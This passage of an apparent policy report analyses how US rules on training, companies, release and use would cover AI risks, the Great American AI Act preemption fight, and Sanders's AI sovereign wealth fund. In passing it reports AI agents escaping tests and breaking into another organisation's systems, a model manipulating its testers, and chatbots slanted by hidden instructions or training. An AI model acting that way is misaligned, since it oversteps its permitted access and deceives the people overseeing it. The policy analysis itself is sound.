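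Rules on internal use still need to define when use begins, because developers test a model throughout its training. The duties could start when the model can run programs or reach a network without a person approving each step. This would probably have covered OpenAI's agents before they escaped, since the company gave them tools to carry out cyberattacks. It would not cover a model that can only talk, even if it manipulated the engineers testing it.

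### Three cases

Suppose the political consultancy downloads a model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tunes it to choose persuasive replies, and has it argue with voters through fake accounts. The training run is far below every threshold, and the consultancy spends too little for a company rule to apply to it. If the original developer is large enough, a company rule could require it to consider this misuse before publishing even a small model, whereas a model-by-model threshold would not.

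A rule on use fits the consultancy best, provided officials can identify the firm and it operates where they can enforce the rule. In the US, the rule's wording must also withstand legal challenges. Curl and Rozenshtein report that over half the states require disclaimers on deceptive AI-generated campaign media or ban its distribution, but federal courts have blocked such laws in California and Hawaii because they could discourage parody and satire. A rule against concealing that an account belongs to a bot might be more likely to be upheld, since no court would have to judge the message.

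Next, suppose a start-up with twelve employees builds a companion app on a large developer's model and instructs the companion to become upset whenever a user says goodbye. The model may be above the threshold, but the American frontier laws would make its developer look for risks of mass casualties, not for emotional manipulation. The start-up did not train the model and has little money, but it wrote the instruction and could easily delete it. One of Curl and Rozenshtein's factors is whether a rule puts responsibility on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, which here is plainly the start-up. A test at release might also find the problem, but not if the start-up added the instruction afterwards.

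The last case is a frontier agent that breaks into another organisation's systems during a test, as happened at Hugging Face. A release rule does not apply. Most rules on use do not apply either, because they protect customers, voters or patients, and the agent had no customers. A training rule applies if its duties include secure testing. A company rule could cover the test environment, the staff who watched it and the warning signs they missed.

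| Rule | Persuasion bot from a small open model | Companion app on another firm's model | Agent that breaks out of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, above 10^25 or 10^26 operations | No | Only the model's developer, for the dangers the law lists | Yes, if duties begin before release |
| Company, above $1 billion in research spending | Not the consultancy; possibly the original developer | Not the start-up; possibly the developer that supplies it | Yes |
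| Release | Possibly when the developer publishes the weights; not the consultancy's private copy | Yes, but the start-up can change the app later | No |
| Use | Yes, if the law covers campaigning and officials can find the operator | Yes | Mostly not; hacking and liability law apply afterwards |

No single rule in the table covers all three cases. A rule on the company and a rule on use would together cover the last two, and would also cover the first if they can be applied to the consultancy.

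### The Great American AI Act and the states

American legislators are disputing which level of government should regulate each stage. Section 121 of the draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would for three years preempt state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still regulate deployed AI systems. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, adds that general laws on privacy, civil rights and labour would still apply, and that product liability claims would still be allowed.

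Federal versions would replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could help enforce the federal versions. California would lose AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires companies with more than a million monthly users to mark AI-generated images, audio and video.

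The watermark requirement in SB 942 shows how hard it is to separate development from use. The watermark appears when someone uses the product, but the company has to build it in, and Trahan's office treats the requirement as a rule on development. A company might likewise argue that New York's ban on chatbots that flatter minors is a rule on development, since the easiest way to comply may be to retrain the model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter that the industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

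The draft would also cause disputes over internal use. It protects state laws on what happens upon or after deployment, but a developer that uses a model only internally has not deployed it. California's requirement that developers report the risks of internal use would therefore not be protected. A court would have to decide whether a company that uses its own unreleased model to write software is still developing it.

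The best argument for dividing the work this way is that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. It can hardly train one version for Utah and another for Vermont, whereas an app can show different notices in each state. One state's training rule can therefore become a national rule that voters in other states never chose. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the draft, warned of falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws".

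Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses. His group estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group's economist assumes preemption would bring. The estimate therefore shows little about the value of this draft, which would leave most state laws on use in place.

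Opponents object that states would lose power over the stage that matters most for safety, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) said that states had protected families for two decades while Congress stalled, and called restricting them "a generational mistake". The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed preempting state laws on either the development or the use of AI. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Some industry groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's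 *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

The sponsors present the three-year limit as a way to make Congress return to the subject. But if Congress did nothing, developers' federal transparency and audit duties would expire on the day the states regained their powers, and the states would have to revive rules that nobody had applied for three years.

The draft did not go forward as a single bill, which might have needed approval from eight House committees. Saxena reports that the sponsors divided most of it into 11 bills and put the safety rules in the separate FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b) of that act's July text is narrower than the draft. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state rules for deployers and users, or state rules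 that protect minors.

Trahan's November revision moves closer to the opponents' position by making the federal rules a minimum. Each state could then add its own requirements, which would meet much of the states' objection but bring back the industry's. Courts would also have to decide which law is more protective. For example, if federal law required 20 companies to report incidents within 72 hours, and a state required only the five largest to report within 24 hours, the state's deadline would be shorter but would apply to fewer companies.

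In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House has since tried to limit those laws without Congress. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In February 2026 his administration told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, that would have made large developers publish safety plans. The bill died in the state Senate. EPIC argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can displace state laws by itself.

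*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a discussion on 1 December at which Fiefia criticised the proposed freeze, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, a division close to the one in the draft. But he plans to bring back his Utah bill, which the July text of the FRONTIER Act would largely block. Under Trahan's floor, Utah could keep the bill's rules if a court found them more protective than the federal law.

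## Would changing who owns AI companies reduce the risks?

Rules on training, on companies and on use don't change who owns AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to give the public a 50% stake in every large American AI company, and President Trump has considered smaller government stakes.

New owners make AI safer only if they influence the people who control the models. Those people are usually managers and engineers, who can stop a training run, rewrite a chatbot's instructions or shut a system down. An engineer can change what a chatbot tells millions of people without owning any shares. A share normally carries a right to part of the profits and a vote on who runs the business, but a pensioner who invests through a fund can receive AI profits without ever casting a vote.

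### What Sanders's bill would do

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would fill a sovereign wealth fund, a pool of investments that a state owns, by taxing any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI business. AI business includes AI data centres, the chips and other equipment in them, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year as training methods improve.

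The tax would reach well beyond frontier developers. A maker of warehouse robots with $250 million in sales would have to give up half of its ownership, but a laboratory that spent billions on a dangerous model and had nothing to sell would owe nothing. This is because the bill counts sales, whereas some company-based rules count research spending.

Companies would pay the tax in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to the government, which would then hold 100 out of 200. The company could not hand over 50 of its existing shares instead. Whenever it later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to issue the same number to the government, although Sanders calls this a one-time tax.

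Companies with other lines of business would first have to separate their AI business from the rest within 90 days. The AI company could not lend to a non-AI business, share directors with one or be owned by one. Google's parent company, for example, would have to decide where to divide its search engine from its AI.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. It would vote the shares and put as many directors on each company's board as those shares allowed. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors could pursue these goals even at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for it.

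Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, on direct payments and on needs such as health care and housing. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* promises more than $1,000 per person to start with. With about 340 million Americans, the sum works:

0.05 × $7 trillion / 340 million ≈ $1,030

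The cash would be harder to find. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares (though it does not otherwise forbid sales), so the money would have to come mainly from company dividends. Since the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for it to receive $350 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts all AI-related investment in the US this year at close to $600 billion. Companies spending this heavily on data centres could not pay such dividends any time soon.

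The bill also forbids using the fund to rescue an insolvent AI company. But Congress could rescue one with other money, and voters who relied on the payments might demand it.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Like Sanders's superintelligence ban, the bill will lapse in January unless he reintroduces it. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

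### What half the votes can do

Suppose the fund has 100 votes and private shareholders have the other 100. A proposal needs more than half the votes to pass, so the fund can defeat any merger or change to the company's charter. It cannot pass anything if every private shareholder votes against it. In practice many small shareholders don't vote. If the holders of 20 private shares stay away, the fund has this share of the votes cast:

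100 / 180 ≈ 56%

The fund would then win any vote that requires only a majority of votes cast, which could include the election of directors. A merger usually needs a majority of all shares, so the fund would still need another shareholder's support. The bill's penalty for underpaying the tax seems meant to raise the fund's stake to 60%, which would be a majority by either measure.

The change would be greatest at companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes. If a company has 80 ordinary shares with one vote each and its founder holds 20 shares with ten votes each, the founder has 200 of 280 votes, or 71%. The fund would receive matching shares of both kinds, doubling the total to 560 votes and reducing the founder's portion to 36%, which is too little to overrule everyone else.

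However, shareholders rarely vote on the decisions that matter most for safety, which they leave to directors and managers. If the fund had five of ten directors, they could block new projects that need the board's approval but could not stop a project already under way. Suppose the managers are already training a model that those five consider dangerous. A motion to stop the training would fail by five votes to five. But if the managers needed the board's approval for a $10 billion data centre, the same five directors could refuse it until outside experts had tested the model.

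Directors can also see internal records, so the fund's representatives might learn that an AI system had escaped from a test environment and that the company had not reported it to anyone. They could raise it with the managers, but the commission's public reports could not reveal important confidential information.

The strongest safety argument for common ownership is that it might end the race between companies. A developer that delays a release on its own may lose customers to a rival, but an owner with half the votes at every developer could ask them all to wait. However, the bill forbids the commission to vote its shares in a way that coordinates how competitors behave, which would probably include a joint six-month delay. American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, doubts that anyone could enforce this rule when the government's directors at every company have the same goals. Sanders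 could add an exception to the bill that allows joint delays for safety.

### Stakes without control, and control without stakes

The Trump administration already owns stakes in many companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals worth a total of about $30 billion.

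The largest of these government stakes is about 10% of the chip maker Intel, for which the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion. The stake is passive, with no board seat and no right to information, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. By contrast, the government has a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some company decisions. A golden share that let the government veto the release of dangerous models would do more for safety than a large passive stake.

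Trump has ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies, but when TIME asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In early December he was also considering a stake in Nvidia, according to CBS News.

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund so that people share in the gains from AI, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. Sam Altman then suggested that every leading American developer give 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* puts OpenAI's 5% at $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year,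 OpenAI's contribution would provide about $6 a year per American.

A shareholder with 5% of the votes cannot block anything, so OpenAI's plan would do nothing directly for safety. Investors told Axios that it looked like a publicity stunt (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Anthropic has also supported wealth funds, and Sanders's bill quotes it as wanting one that would "shape the sector's behavior", which is more than OpenAI's plan would do. Both Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in the company.

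Officials can influence AI companies without owning them. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during talks with the administration before a release (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He did not say what the changes were, so outsiders cannot tell whether they made the model safer.

Full nationalisation would give the government the power to appoint the managers and order them to stop development. A single state project would also gather the best researchers and chips in one programme, as the Manhattan Project did for the atomic bomb. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on that model to build artificial general intelligence. Such a project would end the race between American companies and leave fewer sites to protect from spies. But the recommendation was about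 beating China, so the government might race in the companies' place. Military secrecy would also keep out independent evaluators, who catch mistakes that insiders miss.

Publicly built models are a much more modest idea. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model whose training data and methods anyone can inspect. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

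6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than two thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. California's SB 53 also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster. Such projects give researchers something to study and citizens an alternative to commercial chatbots, but they do not restrain other developers. Britain's £500 million sovereign AI fund instead invests in private start-ups, according to the Congressional Research Service.

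### Corporate forms that already exist

Some AI companies adopted unusual forms of ownership partly for safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of these corporations must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose in the company's charter and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware law lets directors put safety ahead of profit but rarely forces them to. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance these interests, so a member of the public who thinks a model is too dangerous cannot.

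Who appoints an AI company's directors matters more than who owns the company. Anthropic designed a trust to elect most of its board, and the trust's members have no financial interest in the company. Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. These arrangements can put people in charge who would accept a loss to prevent a disaster.

Alternative ownership structures can also fail under pressure. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power it needed, but it could not run the company without the employees. A government that nationalised an AI developer might face the same problem.

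Sanders's bill could even weaken one of these safeguards. Anthropic's trust elects directors through a special class of shares, and the bill would give the fund half of every class. The trustees might then need the commission's agreement to elect a director. That would be an improvement only if the commission cared more about safety than the trustees do.

| Arrangement | Who receives the profits | Who votes | Control over safety | Status in early December 2026 |
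|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's wealth fund | Half to the public, the rest to private owners | Commission has half the votes | Can block board decisions; can rarely compel them | Senate bill, introduced 18 June 2026 |
| Passive stake, as at Intel | Small share to the government | Government has no governance rights | None | Exists at Intel; Trump has suggested stakes in AI developers |
| OpenAI's 5% idea | Small share to the public | Too few votes to block anything | None | Early proposal |
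| Nationalisation or a single state project | The government | The government | Full, as long as staff cooperate | Trump has ruled out nationalisation |
| Publicly built model | Usually no profits | A public body runs the project | Over that model only | Apertus released in 2025 |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders, a trust or a foundation | Depends on who appoints the directors | Anthropic and OpenAI |

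### Would a public owner want to slow down?

Sanders says that the public must be able to slow AI down. There is a good economic argument that a public owner would do so more readily than a private one. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could add $100 billion to its value by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The shareholders can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is

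0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

and they favour the release. The public's expected loss is twenty times larger:

0.01 × $20 trillion = $200 billion

If the public owned half the company, it would gain $50 billion from the release but should still reject it. Public ownership could succeed where liability fails because the people who would suffer the damage would have votes.

But commissioners and politicians, not the people who would suffer the damage, would cast those votes, and they might pay more attention to the yearly payment. If a safety delay reduced the value of Sanders's $7 trillion fund by 3%, or $210 billion, the payment would fall by about $31 per person. People would see the smaller payment but not the disaster that the delay had prevented.

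Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports an argument by Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute that the government cannot stay neutral if it holds a stake in AI companies while also buying from, taxing and investigating them. The American Action Forum expects companies to use the government's directors on their boards to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors.

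In tobacco, state ownership has not always led to strict regulation. Japan's finance ministry owns about a third of Japan Tobacco, and health campaigners have long blamed this for the country's weak smoking rules. The ministry was not a strict regulator, even though it represents people who die from smoking as well as people who benefit from the dividends.

Sanders's bill contains some protection against this. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, nor work for one for five years after leaving, and growth is not among their goals. The government already wants AI companies to grow, because it taxes their profits. But promising every voter $1,000 a year would make that pressure much greater, and Congress, which would decide on the payments, also writes the safety laws.

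A small nonvoting stake is probably the worst arrangement for safety, because it would give the government a reason to go easy on the company and no new way to control it. Sanders's bill would at least give the government some control. A regulator that can suspend a model, as the Commerce Secretary could under the FRONTIER Act, would have more control than half the board seats would provide, and would not depend on the company's dividends.

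### Who decides what a chatbot tells voters

Public ownership could reduce one long-term risk, a lasting concentration of power among a few private owners, by moving some of that power to the state. But the state might misuse it, for example by using its control of the chatbots people consult every day to influence what they believe about the government.

A government that owned an AI company could use its chatbot to sway the public without ordering any lies. In the persuasion experiments, a short instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence made a model noticeably more persuasive. Officials who wanted support for a war could have a chatbot present the strongest arguments for it first and at greater length. Every sentence might be true, and users would have no reason to suspect anything.

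Private owners can do this too. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed because the change was clumsy, and they might have missed a subtler one.

The state is more dangerous in this respect because it could influence all the companies at once. Suppose four chatbots each have a quarter of the public as regular users, and a slanted chatbot moves its users' opinions by 4 points on a 100-point scale. One private owner who slants his chatbot moves the national average by 1 point, and people can compare its answers with those of the other three. A government that slants all four moves the average by 4 points and leaves people no unslanted chatbot for comparison. The state also has police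 and prosecutors to use against critics. However, citizens can vote a government out, which they cannot do to a private owner such as Musk.

Keeping the state from owning shares in AI companies would not remove the danger. China requires chatbots to respect socialist core values whoever owns them, although the Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese government's investments often come with decision-making rights. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. A company that wants those contracts has a reason to adjust its model for all its users.

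*Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (Reason, 2026) points out that authoritarian governments use wealth funds to stay in power, though it calls such extreme abuse unlikely in America. It adds that even Norway has struggled to keep politics out of its fund's investments.

If Sanders's fund held half the shares in an AI company and the fund's directors persuaded it to play down criticism of the president, American courts might not be much help to users. In 1995 the Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government under the First Amendment, because the government had created it by a special law for public purposes and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The AI company would probably not meet that test, so a user would find it hard to claim that the state had censored anyone.

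### Independent boards and published instructions

The commission's independence would therefore matter a lot. The president could choose commissioners only from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and no more than four of the seven could belong to one party. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

These rules would work best when different parties hold Congress and the White House, as they will from January. If one party held both, its leaders would write the lists, its president would choose from them, and four loyal members could win every vote. The five-year terms would not be staggered, so one president could replace most of the commission at about the same time. The protection against dismissal may not last, since in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several independent agencies while they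 challenged their dismissals.

Outside scrutiny could make up for some of this. When the government bought into banks during the 2008 financial crisis, Congress set up a special inspector general, an oversight panel and regular audits. Today's government stakes have none of these, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). Even with those safeguards, the inspector told Congress in 2009 that taxpayers were getting too little information about the bank programme. Sanders's commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, but the bill creates no inspector to oversee it. Voting records would not reveal informal pressure, such as a director phoning an engineer about the chatbot's political answers.

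Publishing a model's instructions would do more to reduce manipulation than changing who owns the company. After the Grok incident, xAI began to publish the instructions that Grok receives before each conversation. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes more generally how its models should behave. If a company had to publish every change to its chatbot's instructions, journalists could spot a new line telling the chatbot to praise a minister.

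A government or owner could get around this by slanting the training. A developer can reward replies that favour one party until the model produces them without any instruction, much as researchers trained a model to pick out persuasive replies. To detect this, auditors would need access to the training records and would have to ask the model matching questions about rival parties. They would also have to check that the company actually uses the instructions it publishes.

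Sanders's bill requires none of this, and it does not bar the commission's directors from interfering with what a chatbot says about elections. Congress could add such a ban without giving anything up. It could also give the fund shares without votes, so that politicians could not interfere through directors. But politicians would still want the companies to grow, and the companies would still want to please them.
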